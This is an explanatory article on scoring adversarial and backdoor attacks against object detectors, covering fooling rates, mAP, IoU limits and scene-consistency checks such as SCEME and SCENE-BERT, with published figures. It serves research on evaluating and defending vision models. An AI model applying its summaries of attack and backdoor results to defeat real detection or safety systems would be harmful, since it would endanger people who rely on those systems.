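# Measuring attacks on object detectors: fooling rates that require both the target label and a consistent scene

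## What does an attack on an object detector aim at, and what does a fooling rate count?

An object detector is a computer-vision model that finds and names the objects in a picture. An adversarial attack deliberately alters the picture, often too slightly for a person to notice, to make the model return something false. Researchers usually summarize such an attack by its fooling rate, the percentage of attempts that succeed. The measure comes from the study of simpler models, where it was clear what counted as success. Success is harder to define for object detectors, and harder still when the system includes a consistency check, which flags scenes whose objects do not fit together.

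### The output of an object detector

An image classifier assigns one label to a whole picture, while an object detector picks out rectangles worth labelling and labels each one. *Adversarial Examples that Fool Detectors* (2017) made this distinction when, by its account, nobody had yet shown a successful attack on a detector.

Each entry in a detector's list has a box, a label and a confidence score between 0 and 1. For a street photograph the list might read: car, 0.93; person, 0.88; person, 0.41. Whoever runs the detector also sets a threshold, and the detector outputs only boxes that score above it. The formal definition in *ObjectSeeker* (2022) treats this threshold as an input to the detector, along with the image. At a threshold of 0.5, the second person is not in the output. An attack that lowers an object's score from 0.55 to 0.45 therefore makes it vanish for a user whose threshold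 is 0.5, but not for one whose threshold is 0.4. Some newer models have no such threshold. Vision-language models, which take a picture and a written request, often return a single box, so *A Unified Evaluation Framework of Physical Adversarial Robustness* (2026) uses their answer directly and applies a threshold of 0.5 to ordinary detectors.

To decide whether a reported box belongs to a particular object, researchers compare it with a box that a person has drawn around that object. The usual measure is intersection over union (IoU), which is the area the two boxes share divided by the total area they cover. It runs from 0 (no overlap) to 1 (identical boxes). Suppose the true box is 100 pixels wide and 100 high, and the detector returns a box of the same size, 50 pixels too far to the right. The shared area is 50 × 100 = 5,000 pixels, and the total area is 10,000 + 10,000 − 5,000 = 15,000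 pixels. The IoU is therefore only 0.33, even though half of each box lies inside the other. *The Pascal Visual Object Classes Challenge* (Everingham, Eslami and colleagues) requires an IoU above 0.5 for a correct detection, so it would reject this box, but the box would pass the limit of 0.3 that *Context-Aware Transfer Attacks for Object Detection* (Cai, Xie and colleagues, 2022) uses when counting successful attacks.

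### The two collections of pictures

Most of the experiments on attacks and consistency checks use two public datasets. PASCAL VOC comes from a yearly competition that Everingham and colleagues ran until 2012, using photographs from Flickr. It has 20 labels: person, six animals, seven vehicles and six household things such as sofa and potted plant. MS COCO is larger, and its images are more crowded. Its makers looked for pictures of objects in ordinary surroundings rather than posed singly. They planned 91 labels and released 80.

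*Connecting the Dots* (Li, Zhu and colleagues, 2020) reports that an average VOC picture holds about 2.3 objects with 1.4 different labels, while an average COCO picture holds 7.7 objects with 3.5 labels. According to *Microsoft COCO* (2014), over 60% of VOC pictures contain a single kind of object, compared with only 10% of COCO pictures. Most VOC pictures therefore have no second kind of object for a false label to clash with, although the background may still reveal that the label is false. The pictures that researchers attack don't always match these averages. Cai and colleagues, for instance, drew 500 pictures at random from those with two to six objects.

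### Three things an attacker may want

Li and colleagues distinguish three aims. In a mislabelling attack, which they call "miscategorization", the detector still reports the object but gives it the wrong label. In a hiding attack, the detector fails to report the object, either because its score drops too low or because the detector treats that part of the image as background. In an appearing attack, the detector reports an object of the kind the attacker wants where there is only background.

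How hard each aim is depends heavily on the conditions. In *ADC*, Yin, Li and colleagues (2021) gave the attacker full knowledge of the detector and first tried a plain attack that ignored any consistency check. On VOC it succeeded in 97.02% of mislabelling attempts, 98.57% of hiding attempts and 90.51% of appearing attempts. On COCO the appearing figure fell to 78.13%, while the other two stayed above 93%. In *Out-of-the-box* (2025), by contrast, the attacker could not see inside the detector, and changing an existing label was by far the hardest aim. Almost every method failed at it outright or succeeded less than 3% of the time. A fooling rate that pools the three aims, or doesn't state the aim, could therefore take almost any value.

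Attacks can also be targeted or untargeted. As the survey *Beyond Vulnerabilities* (Guo, Qian and colleagues, 2025) explains, the attacker chooses the false output in advance in a targeted attack, while any error will do in an untargeted one. A targeted mislabelling attack tries to change the label of one object, the attacked object, to a label the attacker has chosen, the target label. With the 20 labels of VOC, an untargeted mislabelling attack on a car can succeed through any of 19 wrong labels, while a targeted one succeeds only if the detector outputs the target label.

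Yin and colleagues chose targeted attacks because they are harder and because some target labels may be more difficult than others to get past a consistency check. They drew the target label at random. Cai and colleagues also drew it at random, but only from labels absent from the original picture, partly to avoid counting errors. If the attacker wants a cow reported as a sofa and a real sofa stands beside the cow, a careless count may mistake the detection of the real sofa for a successful attack.

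The stricter requirement that a chosen object receive a chosen false label applies only to targeted mislabelling, because hiding attacks have no target label and appearing attacks have a target label but no attacked object.

### How much the attacker may change, and how much the attacker knows

Anyone can fool a detector by painting over the picture, so experiments limit the alteration. The perturbation budget is the largest change allowed to any pixel, usually on a scale of 0 to 255. Under a budget of 10, a pixel value of 120 may end up anywhere from 110 to 130, a shift of up to about 4% of the scale, and every pixel may change by that much. In *Universal adversarial perturbations*, Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and colleagues (2016) chose 10 for their tests on image classifiers to keep the change nearly invisible, and Yin and colleagues adopted the same budget for their attacks on detectors.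 Stickers on a real sign, by contrast, may change pixels a great deal, but only on the sign's surface.

The success rate depends heavily on the budget. Cai and colleagues ran a plain mislabelling attack, which changed only the attacked object's label, on VOC pictures against Faster R-CNN, a widely used detector. It succeeded 40.0% of the time at a budget of 10, 65.2% at 20 and 70.6% at 30. Yin and colleagues' 97.02% also comes from Faster R-CNN and VOC pictures, at a budget of 10. The two studies differ in several ways, so no single cause explains the whole gap. One notable difference is that Cai and colleagues prepared each alteration to work on two detectors at once, which they offer as one reason their rates are low even with full access.

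Tests also differ in how much access the attacker has to the model. In a white-box test, the attacker knows the model's design and its parameters, the numbers set by training. In a black-box test, the attacker sees only the model's inputs and outputs. In a grey-box test, the attacker has partial knowledge, such as the design but not the parameters. When the attacker can't access the model, they can prepare the alteration on a stand-in, called a surrogate detector, and the experimenter then measures success on a separate tested detector.

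An attack built on a surrogate can succeed much less often on other detectors. Cai and colleagues used two surrogates, Faster R-CNN and YOLOv3. At a budget of 10 on VOC, the plain attack succeeded 40.0% of the time on Faster R-CNN and 53.8% on YOLOv3. The same alterations succeeded between 9.2% and 27.4% of the time on six other detectors. The size of the drop seems to depend a good deal on how closely the surrogate resembles the tested detector. In the grey-box test of Yin and colleagues, the surrogate had the same design as the tested detector but different training pictures, and the success rate of their main mislabelling attack fell only from 88.63% with full access to 88.05%.

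### Where the fooling rate comes from

Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues looked for a single pattern of small changes that would mislead an image classifier on almost any photograph. They measured each pattern by its "fooling ratio", or fooling rate, which is the share of images for which the classifier's label changes when the pattern is added. On a validation set of 50,000 images and at a budget of 10, their patterns changed 93.3% of the labels for the classifier CaffeNet and 78.9% for GoogLeNet. *Universal Adversarial Perturbations* (2020), a survey of the work that followed, uses the same definition.

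This rule compares the classifier's outputs before and after the alteration without checking either against the true label, so an image that the classifier first got wrong and then got right would count as fooled. The rule also includes no target label. In those experiments, most of the misled images were given one of a few dominant labels, which nobody had chosen in advance.

With a classifier, each image has one label and is one attempt, so it makes no difference whether the experimenter counts images, labels or attempts. With an object detector, these counts can differ. For example, an attack on a photograph of a car, a person and a bicycle might aim to have the car reported as a bus. After the attack, the detector reports a bus where the car is, a car in the same place with a lower score, and the person, but it no longer reports the bicycle. Whether the attack worked depends on whether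 the remaining car label and the missing bicycle count against it.

By the old rule it did, since the output changed. But boxes and scores are finely graded numbers that shift with almost any alteration of the pixels, so that rule would count nearly everything. *DETOUR* (2026) has a separate definition of success for each aim, and for targeted mislabelling it is enough that the detector gives at least one box in the picture the target label by mistake. The attack on the car passes. It fails under the measure in *Robustness Analysis against Adversarial Patch Attacks in Fully Unmanned Stores* (2025), which requires that the original object disappear while the target label shows up, because the car is still on the list. *BadDet+* (2026) adds a second score for just this situation, to tell an attack that replaces the true label from one that merely sets a false label beside it. (*DETOUR* and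 *BadDet+* deal with backdoors, faults that someone plants during training and that a trigger pattern later sets off, but the scoring problem is the same.)

Hiding attacks have the same problem. Under one definition cited in *A Survey and Evaluation of Adversarial Attacks for Object Detection* (2024), an attack succeeds only if every box in the picture disappears, so losing only the bicycle would not count. The survey lists the "fooling ratio" among its measures but warns that success has to be defined first.

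Papers also differ in what they count. If a picture shows three cows and the detector now calls one of them a horse, the attack has fooled one picture out of one, or one object out of three. *DETOUR* counts pictures. *BadDet+* makes a separate test case for each object. Cai and colleagues look only at the attacked object and ignore the rest of the picture, which comes closest to what a targeted attacker cares about. An attack can then count as a success even if the detector also misses other objects or reports ones that aren't there.

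Perhaps for these reasons, Guo and colleagues use one success rate for classifiers but several measures for detectors: the drop in mAP (mean average precision, the standard accuracy score), the fall in correct detections, the rise in false ones and the share of objects that vanish. These describe damage to the output as a whole, but none of them measures whether the attacker got the specific false result they wanted.

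### A stop sign at a crossing

The rest of the image matters if a person or an automated check looks at whether the objects in it belong together. Li and colleagues start with a well-known example in which a few stickers or some graffiti on a stop sign cause a model to classify it as a speed limit sign. They point out that the stop sign stands at a road junction, near a stop line, a zebra crossing and a street nameplate. A speed limit sign would look odd there to a person, and a consistency check that has learned which objects usually occur together can flag it for the same reason.

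Yin and colleagues caption the scene an unsuccessful attack because the detector labels the stop sign as a speed limit sign, but the check rejects that label as out of place at an intersection. The scene is an illustration rather than a measured result, since neither VOC nor COCO has a label for speed limit signs. The paper's fooling rate would still count this attack as a success, because it is the share of all attempts that fool the detector, whatever the check does afterwards. The failure would show only in a second column, the bypass rate, which is the share of attacks that get past the check after fooling the detector.

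## When does a changed detection count as a success?

An attack achieves target success if the detector reports the attacked object with the target label, under a matching rule that the experimenter states in advance. The rule sets how closely the reported box must overlap the object and whether the detector may also report the object's true label. The experimenter needs to establish target success before checking whether the false label fits the scene.

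Many papers instead report how far the detector's overall accuracy fell. *Towards Powerful and Practical Patch Attacks for 2D Object Detection* (Cao, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) lists nine earlier attacks that cover part of an object with a pattern, called a patch. Researchers measured success by mean average precision (mAP) for eight of the nine, and by mAP alone for five of those.

### What mAP measures

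To compute mAP, a researcher starts with one label, say "horse", and gathers every box that the detector labelled as a horse across the whole test set. A box is a true positive if its IoU with a real horse exceeds a set limit, often 0.5. Each horse can have only one true positive, so a second box on the same horse is a false positive, and so is a box that matches no horse at all. A horse without a matching box is a false negative. Two ratios follow:

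precision = true positives ÷ (true positives + false positives)

recall = true positives ÷ (true positives + false negatives)

The researcher then sorts the boxes by confidence and works down the list, recalculating both ratios after each box. Suppose the test set contains two horses and the detector reports three boxes: a correct one at 0.9, a wrong one at 0.8 and a correct one at 0.7. After the first box, precision is 1 and recall is 0.5. After the second, precision drops to 0.5 and recall stays at 0.5. After the third, precision is 0.67 and recall is 1. Average precision is the area under the curve of precision against recall, here 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.67 = 0.83. The mAP is the mean of average precision over all labels, and papers usually give it on a scale of 0 to 100. Many also average it over IoU limits from 0.5 to 0.95, so tightly placed boxes score higher.

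This calculation does not account for the attacker's aim. Suppose an attack always relabels exactly one object in every COCO picture. The average picture has 7.7 objects, so the detector still finds about 87% of them, and mAP may fall only modestly. But an attack that adds stray boxes across the scene can push mAP towards zero without ever producing the target label.

### When mAP and success come apart

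*BadDet+* compares the two measures directly on UBA, a hiding attack that Luo and colleagues published in 2023. They had judged it by mAP on test images in which every object carried the trigger, the pattern that sets off the planted fault. *BadDet+* repeats that measurement on three detectors and also measures the share of objects that each detector no longer reports under their true label, at an IoU of 0.5.

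| Detector | mAP with the trigger | Objects successfully hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Faster R-CNN | 3.75 | 44.35% |
| FCOS | 4.89 | 28.65% |
| DINO | 0.19 | 97.88% |

Without a planted fault, the same detectors score between 37.0 and 50.4 mAP on ordinary COCO pictures. Judged by mAP, the attack makes all three nearly useless, yet it hides fewer than half of the objects from two of them. According to the paper, this happens because UBA often leaves several boxes on one object, or "phantom" boxes near it, which lower precision even when the detector still finds the object. The test set-up may also explain some of the difference between the two measures, since the original mAP test puts the trigger on every object at once, while the success rate comes from testing one object at a time.

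Different kinds of error are easier to see when a paper reports them separately. In *Towards Physically Realizable Adversarial Attenuation Patch against SAR Object Detection*, Zhang, Qin and Wang (2026) attacked detectors that look for ships in radar images. They note that missed targets, false alarms and shifted boxes can all lower mAP, so they also report the share of ships missed and the number of false boxes per image. Their attack cut mAP (at an IoU of 0.5) from above 96 to 37.2. The detector still found nearly 59% of the ships but also reported about one false box per image.

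Which of two older attacks in the same table is stronger depends on the measure. DPatch lowered mAP slightly more than RobustDPatch did (to 90.4 against 92.2), but RobustDPatch made the detector miss more ships (8.7% against 6.5%) and produce nearly three times as many false boxes (0.143 per image against 0.052). One likely reason is that mAP depends on how the detector ranks its boxes by confidence, and false boxes near the bottom of the ranking barely lower it.

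An attack can also succeed while mAP hardly changes. In *ShrinkBox*, Shahzad, Hanif and colleagues (2025) studied camera-based collision warning, in which a second model estimates the distance to a car from the size of its box. Their planted fault leaves the label unchanged but makes the box too small, so the car seems farther away. They report a 96% success rate with the detector YOLOv9m on street scenes from the KITTI dataset. The average distance error rose from 1.67 metres to 5.51 metres, an increase of nearly a car's length.

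mAP stayed steady here largely because of what Shahzad and colleagues compared the boxes with. They scored the detector against annotations that they had shrunk in the same way, as would happen to a user who tested the model on the attacker's own dataset. Scoring against the true boxes would help, though less than one might expect. In one of their examples the box loses 34% of its area. If the smaller box lies inside the true one, the IoU between them is 0.66, so mAP at the usual limit of 0.5 would still count it as correct. Only the stricter limits would expose it.

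The trigger had a negligible effect on mAP only when the attacker had altered at least 5% of the eligible training objects. With less altered data, accuracy on cars fell visibly when the trigger was present. The 96% success rate comes from a model with 4% altered, which is below that threshold.

Shahzad and colleagues wrote a success rule for their attack because mAP could not measure it. They match each reported box to a shrunken annotation at an IoU of 0.6, then check whether the box's height is closer to the shrunken height than to the true one. If a car's true box is 100 pixels high and the shrunken one is 80, a reported height below 90 is a success. A stricter setting requires a height below 82.

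### Checking the attacked object

For targeted mislabelling, Cai and colleagues rejected mAP because it covers every object in the picture. They count an attack as a success if the detector outputs a box that has the target label and an IoU above 0.3 with the attacked object, and as a failure otherwise.

They choose target labels that are absent from the original picture, so real objects can't supply the required box, but objects that the attack creates still can. Some of their attacks also change or add other objects, and in one example they add a second bird to help turn a person into a bird. In such cases, only the overlap requirement distinguishes the attacked object from a false object nearby with the same label.

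Whether a changed detection counts as a success depends on the attack's aim. In one example, a plain attack was meant to make a detector report a cow as a sofa, but the detector reported nothing near the cow. The paper counts this as a failure, although it would have been a complete success for an attack meant to hide the cow.

The rule doesn't depend on the true label, so the attack counts as a success even if that label stays on the list. The second score in *BadDet+*, the "true detection rate", is the share of attacked objects that the detector still reports under their original label. Like the paper's success rate, it uses an IoU of 0.5.

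The first measure, the share of attacked objects on which the target label appears, can't distinguish replacing the original label from adding a second one. On COCO, an older backdoor attack, BadDet, made the target label appear on 99.48% of attacked objects with Faster R-CNN, but the original label remained on 44.74%, so the attack replaced the label on only about 55%. With FCOS, the target label appeared on 99.45% and the original remained on 75.94%, so only about 24% were replaced. *BadDet+* introduces a newer attack that had nearly the same success rate on Faster R-CNN, 99.45%, but left the original label on only 3.18% of objects.

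The paper traces part of the problem to how detectors are trained. During training, Faster R-CNN and FCOS can match several predictions to one object, while DINO and YOLO match each object to a single prediction, which should make a leftover label less likely. The results on traffic signs fit this explanation. With triggers in fixed positions, the original label remained after BadDet on 85.74% of signs for Faster R-CNN but on 5.77% for DINO. On COCO, though, the original label remained on 58.34% of objects for DINO, more than for Faster R-CNN, so the training method can't fully explain the leftover labels.

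Whether a leftover label matters depends on how the system uses the detections. If a program acts on any "stop sign" in the list, the attack fails as long as that entry remains. If the program keeps only the highest-scoring box in each place, the leftover label may have no effect. *BadDet+* reports both rates, which is the most informative approach.

The IoU limit is a separate choice, and its effect varies from attack to attack. *BadDet+* recalculated its own attack's results at limits from 0.5 to 0.95, and both rates stayed stable up to about 0.8. That attack leaves the box roughly where it was, so a stricter limit excludes little. We can't assume the same for attacks that also shift or break up the box. Cai and colleagues give their fooling rates at 0.3, so we can't tell from those rates how many of the successes would still count at 0.5.

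### Counting pictures instead of objects

The picture-by-picture formulas in *DETOUR* all use an IoU limit, written τ, but leave its value open.

- In targeted mislabelling, at least one box has the target label and an IoU of τ or more with a real object that does not belong to the target label. Untargeted mislabelling needs only a wrong label on such a box.
- In targeted hiding, no box reaches an IoU of τ with any object of the chosen kind. Global hiding extends this to every object in the picture.
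- In a targeted appearing attack, at least one box has the target label and stays below τ with every real object. In the untargeted version, a box with any label will do.

These definitions suit an attacker who wants to disturb the scene anywhere better than one who targets a particular object. Suppose a picture shows ten cars, the attacker wants the nearest one reported as a boat, and the detector reports the farthest one as a boat instead. *DETOUR*'s rule for mislabelling counts the picture as a success, while the rule of Cai and colleagues does not. For hiding, *DETOUR* is stricter than a count by object. If nine of the ten cars vanish, it scores the picture as a failure, though counting by object would give a 90% success rate.

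The two planted-fault papers also define hiding differently. *BadDet+* counts an object as hidden once the detector stops reporting it under its original label, so a car reported as a boat is hidden. *DETOUR*'s hiding formulas ignore labels, so a car with a boat box over it still counts as detected. A mislabelling attack that worked perfectly would therefore score 100% as a hiding attack in *BadDet+* and 0% in *DETOUR*.

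### A stricter rule for hidden pedestrians

Cao and colleagues studied patches meant to hide pedestrians from a car's detector. Besides mAP, some papers in this field report an attack success rate, which is the share of people with no valid detection. Both measures use the same IoU threshold, usually 0.5, and Cao and colleagues argue that both exaggerate the danger in two situations.

The first case is fragmentation. A patch may break one good box into several, perhaps one around the head and another around the legs. If none of them reaches an IoU of 0.5, the person counts as missed, and for mAP each fragment is also a false positive. The second case is a single box that covers too little of the person. If a person is 180 pixels high and the box covers only the top 80 pixels at full width, the IoU is 80 ÷ 180 = 0.44, and the person counts as missed. In both cases, they argue, the car still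 has a detection in its path and would slow down or stop.

Their alternative, the Practical Attack Success Rate (PASR), has three steps. It starts with each person in the picture:

A(person) = 1 if IoU(person, box) = 0 for every reported box, and 0 otherwise

The second step moves to the whole picture:

A(picture) = 1 if A(person) = 1 for at least one person, and 0 otherwise

PASR is then the average of A(picture) over the tested pictures in which the detector initially found at least one person. A person therefore counts as hidden only if no box touches them, but one hidden person is enough for the picture to count as a success.

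This considerably changes the ranking of published attacks. The table shows results for five attacks and a random pattern on Faster R-CNN, averaged over eight datasets. A strong attack has a low mAP and high values in the other two columns. The researchers prepared all the patches shown on a different detector, YOLOv2.

| Patch | mAP | Attack success rate | PASR |
|---|---|---|---|
| P³A | 27.00 | 52.55% | 47.46% |
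| T-SEA | 53.39 | 32.41% | 26.03% |
| AdvTshirt | 62.86 | 36.50% | 44.91% |
| NAP | 65.01 | 34.42% | 43.06% |
| AdvPatch | 74.70 | 24.37% | 31.56% |
| Random pattern | 82.50 | 17.04% | 23.07% |

In the full comparison of 14 attacks and the random pattern, T-SEA ranks second by mAP but beats only the random pattern by PASR. The strict overlap rule seems to account for only part of this fall, because T-SEA is already fifth by the ordinary success rate (middle column), which keeps the limit of 0.5. On YOLOv3 it drops from second place to tenth. On YOLOv2, the detector on which the patch was prepared, it stays second by either measure. The rankings therefore differ when the patch is used on a detector other than the one it was prepared on, where it seems to damage boxes more often than it removes them.

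Cao and colleagues designed their own attack, P³A, with PASR in mind, so its high PASR is not surprising. P³A also leads by mAP, though it does not have the highest PASR in every test. On COCO pictures with patches prepared on YOLOv3, it lowered mAP to 24.27, compared with 47.77 for T-SEA. But it completely hid someone in only 31.62% of the pictures, compared with 38.88% for T-SEA.

Random patterns, which aren't designed to fool detectors, have a PASR between 16% and 23% on the eight detectors. On most of them, this is higher than the same pattern's ordinary success rate, even though PASR's overlap rule is much stricter. PASR is higher because it counts pictures instead of people. If each of five people in a picture has an independent 5% chance of vanishing, the chance that at least one vanishes is 1 − 0.95⁵, or about 23%. Crowded pictures therefore raise PASR, so readers need a random pattern's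 score to judge how much the attack itself contributes.

Cao and colleagues defend counting by picture by arguing that missing even one pedestrian is unacceptable, and they cite a US braking standard that requires cars to pass every test. That is a reasonable standard for road safety. Their assumption that any overlapping box is harmless is less convincing. Every car in the *ShrinkBox* experiment kept a box, so PASR would be zero, yet the distance estimates were wrong by more than five metres on average. A partial box may well be enough to make a car brake, but the car may brake too late.

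### One picture under several rules

An invented picture shows how far the verdict depends on the rule. A horse stands in a meadow, and its true box is 200 pixels wide and 100 high. The attacker wants the detector to report it as a boat, a label found nowhere in the original picture. After the attack, the detector gives two boxes near the horse:

- boat, score 0.72, a box of the true size but 80 pixels too far to the right
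- horse, score 0.55, a box inside the true one that covers 90% of it

The boat box shares 120 × 100 = 12,000 pixels with the true box, and the two boxes together cover 20,000 + 20,000 − 12,000 = 28,000 pixels, so the IoU is 0.43. The horse box has an IoU of 0.90. This output is the first row of the table below, and the other rows are variations on it.

| Boxes near the horse | Boat, IoU above 0.3 | Boat, IoU above 0.5 | Boat, IoU above 0.3, and no horse label | No overlapping box at all |
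|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boat (0.43) and horse (0.90) | success | failure | failure | failure |
| Boat (0.43) | success | failure | success | failure |
| Boat (0.90) and horse (0.90) | success | success | failure | failure |
| Boat (0.90) | success | success | success | failure |
| None | failure | failure | failure | success |

The detector's output in the first row counts as a success under Cai and colleagues' rule and as a failure under the other three. The result can change even if the picture and the matching rule stay the same. If the user raises the confidence threshold from 0.5 to 0.6, the detector no longer reports the horse box and its output becomes that of the second row, where the attack also succeeds under the third rule.

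The choice of τ can also change which kind of attack the boat box at 0.43 seems to show. With *DETOUR*'s τ set at 0.3, the detector has mislabelled the horse. With τ at 0.5, the box no longer matches the horse, so in the second row the formulas count a horse that disappeared and a boat that appeared. This could badly distort a comparison, because appearing attacks are often much easier than mislabelling ones. Most methods in *Out-of-the-box* nearly always failed to change a label, but they succeeded more than 80% of the time at adding a box on the detector RT-DETR.

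The last column uses the overlap rule from PASR for a purpose Cao and colleagues did not design it for. The rule rejects the fourth row, where the attacker got the intended result of a well-placed boat and no horse. It accepts only the fifth, where the boat never appeared. Applying the rule only to boxes labelled "horse" would correct the result for the fourth row but still accept the fifth. It would also accept a horse reported as a sofa, because the formula doesn't include the target label.

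For targeted mislabelling, the rule has to include the target label and tie it to the attacked object, as the rule of Cai and colleagues does. A limit of 0.3 allows more error in the box's position than the more common 0.5, so papers would be most useful if they gave results at both. They should also report how often the true label remained, because a horse still detected beside the boat changes the list of objects that a consistency check receives.

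## How does a consistency check decide that a scene is plausible?

A consistency check compares a detector's output with patterns in ordinary pictures, which can reveal errors such as a horse reported as a boat. Overlapping teams at the University of California, Riverside, have published three such checks, which differ mainly in the information they take from the detector. The co-occurrence graph uses only the labels, SCENE-BERT also uses rough positions, and SCEME uses the detector's internal features.

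### Counting which labels appear together

In *Zero-Query Transfer Attacks on Context-Aware Object Detectors*, Cai, Rane and colleagues (2022) use the simplest of the three checks. For every two labels i and j, they count how many pairs of objects with those labels appear together in the training pictures, and call the count G(i, j). They draw a graph with one node for each label and link two nodes if their count is above zero. A list of reported objects passes only if every pair of labels in it is linked. VOC's 20 labels give 190 possible pairs, and COCO's 80 labels give 3,160.

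Their example is a street scene with a person, a crosswalk and a stop sign. All three pairs have links, so the list passes. If an attack changes the crosswalk's label to "boat", the pairs become person and boat, person and stop sign, and boat and stop sign. The first two have links, but in this example no training picture shows a boat with a stop sign, so the list fails. A list of person, boat and water would pass, even for a photograph of a street, because the check uses the labels and not the photograph. (The example is schematic, since neither VOC nor COCO has a label for crosswalks.)

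Under the basic rule, one odd training picture is enough to create a link. A stricter version keeps a link only if G(i, j) is greater than a threshold, η. Suppose the training pictures contain 900 pairs of a person and a boat, 600 of a person and a stop sign, and 3 of a boat and a stop sign. The list of person, boat and stop sign passes at η = 0, which is the basic rule, but fails at η = 5 because there are too few pairs of a boat and a stop sign.

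Raising η makes the check reject some genuine pictures. At η = 0 every training picture passes, because its own objects created the links, but at η = 5 the few genuine pictures of a boat near a stop sign would fail. The threshold also affects rare labels more than common ones. COCO has more than 100,000 labelled people but fewer than 1,000 hair dryers, so the same η removes many more of the hair dryer's links.

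The graph checks only pairs of labels, so three labels can pass together even if no training picture shows all three. It also ignores the objects' relative size, their position and their relation to the background, as Cai and colleagues note, so a boat in the sky passes as easily as one on a lake.

### SCEME: one model of normal context for each label

Li and colleagues built SCEME to work inside the detector Faster R-CNN, which finds objects in two stages. The first stage proposes regions that may contain an object, often several for the same object. The second stage gives each region a label or classes it as background. SCEME then checks each region in four steps:

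1. It links the region to every other proposed region and to a node that stands for the whole picture.
2. It starts from a list of numbers, r, that describes the region's appearance, and updates r with information from the other regions and the whole picture. Four more lists of numbers, called gates, control how much of the old description each update keeps and how much outside information it lets in.
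3. It joins r and the four gates into a "context profile", x = [r, γu1, γu2, γr1, γr2].
4. It passes the profile to the auto-encoder for the label that the detector reported. An auto-encoder is a neural network that compresses its input and then tries to rebuild it. It does this well only for inputs that resemble its training data, so a large difference between the input and the rebuilt version, called the reconstruction error, raises a flag.

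Li and colleagues trained a separate auto-encoder for each label, using only unaltered pictures. If an attack makes the detector report a stop sign as a speed limit sign, the auto-encoder for speed limit signs has to rebuild a profile that reflects a road junction, so its error should be high.

The profile can reflect relationships between regions on the same object, between different objects, between an object and the background near it, and between an object and the whole scene. Li and colleagues wanted the system to rely on these relationships more than on appearance, so they randomly dropped parts of the appearance description during training.

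An auto-encoder needs many examples of its label. For VOC, Li and colleagues trained 21, one for each label and one for background. For COCO they trained only 12, ten for labels with plenty of examples, one for the stop sign and one for background. On COCO, they tested mislabelling attacks only with false labels from this set, so the results give little evidence about the other 69 labels.

### SCENE-BERT: the object list as a sentence

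A language model can predict a missing word from the words around it. Yin, Li and colleagues showed in *Exploiting Multi-Object Relationships for Detecting Adversarial Attacks in Complex Scenes* (2021) that the same method can predict a missing object from the other objects in a picture.

SCENE-BERT divides the picture into a three-by-three grid. Each reported object becomes one "word", which combines its label with the cell that contains the centre of its box. The vocabulary therefore has 20 × 9 = 180 words for VOC and 80 × 9 = 720 for COCO. The words, sorted by cell, form a sentence. The model trains on sentences made from the true labels, with some words masked, and learns to predict the masked words.

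To check a new picture, SCENE-BERT masks each word in turn and predicts it from the rest. Each object's score is the model's confidence in the word the detector reported for it, or zero if that word is not among the model's predictions. The picture's score is the lowest of its objects' scores.

Suppose a detector reports a person, a horse and a boat. With each word masked in turn, the model gives "person" a confidence of 0.40, "horse" 0.15 and "boat" 0.01. The picture's score is the lowest of these, 0.01, so a threshold of 0.05 would flag it. One misplaced object is therefore enough to flag a picture, however well the others fit. Using the lowest score probably also makes false alarms more likely in crowded pictures, which contain more unaltered objects that could score badly.

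In one example from Yin and colleagues, SCENE-BERT wrongly flagged an unaltered picture of a boat near a cow, because that combination was rare or absent in the training data. In another, it missed an attack that changed a person's label to "horse", because people and horses often appear together.

They argue that false labels that fit the scene are likely to do less harm. For instance, a car that mistakes a bus for another car will probably still avoid it. The argument is reasonable for the bus, but less so for their own example of a person labeled as a horse.

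SCENE-BERT doesn't depend on the design of the detector. Yin and colleagues used it with both Faster R-CNN and YOLO without retraining either, while SCEME works only with Faster R-CNN and needs retraining whenever that model changes.

### ROC curves and AUC

SCEME and SCENE-BERT both produce a score, and the user has to choose the threshold for flagging an input. A stricter threshold catches more attacks but causes more false alarms. Researchers show this trade-off with a receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve, which plots the share of altered inputs caught against the false alarm rate at every threshold.

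Suppose a check gives three altered pictures suspicion scores of 0.9, 0.6 and 0.4, and four clean pictures 0.5, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1. With a threshold of 0.55, it catches two of the three altered pictures and raises no false alarms. With a threshold of 0.35, it catches all three but also flags one of the four clean pictures. The area under the curve (AUC) summarizes all the thresholds in one number:

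AUC = 0.25 × 2/3 + 0.75 × 1 = 0.92

The AUC is also the chance that a randomly chosen altered input looks more suspicious than a randomly chosen clean one. In the example, this holds for 11 of the 12 possible pairs, which again gives 0.92. A perfect check has an AUC of 1, and random guessing gives 0.5.

The AUC does not measure how many attacks a check catches in use, because that depends on the threshold. On stop signs, SCEME caught between 54% and 93% of attacks, depending on the false alarm rate that Li and colleagues allowed.

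### How well the three approaches separate altered inputs from clean ones

The table gives AUCs for attacks that make small changes to the pixels. Some rows count regions and others count whole pictures.

| Check | Unit | Dataset and detector | Mislabelling | Hiding | Appearing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Co-occurrence baseline | region | VOC, Faster R-CNN | 0.675 | not applicable | not applicable |
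| Co-occurrence baseline | region | COCO, Faster R-CNN | 0.605 | not applicable | not applicable |
| SCEME | region | VOC, Faster R-CNN | 0.938 | 0.981 | 0.869 |
| SCEME | region | COCO, Faster R-CNN | 0.959 | 0.984 | 0.886 |
| SCEME | picture | VOC, Faster R-CNN | 0.93 | 0.95 | 0.87 |
| SCENE-BERT | picture | VOC, Faster R-CNN | 0.88 | 0.74 | 0.88 |
| SCENE-BERT | picture | VOC, YOLO | 0.89 | 0.74 | 0.90 |
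| SCENE-BERT | picture | COCO, Faster R-CNN | 0.84 | 0.55 | 0.85 |
| SCENE-BERT | picture | COCO, YOLO | 0.86 | 0.55 | 0.88 |

The fairest comparison of SCEME and SCENE-BERT is per picture, on VOC with Faster R-CNN. Yin and colleagues scored each picture for SCEME by the highest reconstruction error it found there. SCEME was 0.05 ahead on mislabelling attacks and 0.21 ahead on hiding attacks, while SCENE-BERT was 0.01 ahead on appearing attacks. They did not repeat this comparison on COCO because SCEME can't learn a good auto-encoder for labels that rarely occur.

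The co-occurrence baseline comes from Li and colleagues and is a softer version of the pass-or-fail graph. It combines how often labels appear together in training with the detector's confidence in each label, and measures how far the resulting relationships differ from the usual ones. We therefore can't infer from its low scores exactly how the graph would perform, but they suggest that co-occurrence alone can be weak evidence. The baseline did even worse on COCO, where most pictures contain several kinds of object, than on VOC, so VOC's many single-object pictures can't be the main problem, though they may have lowered its score there.

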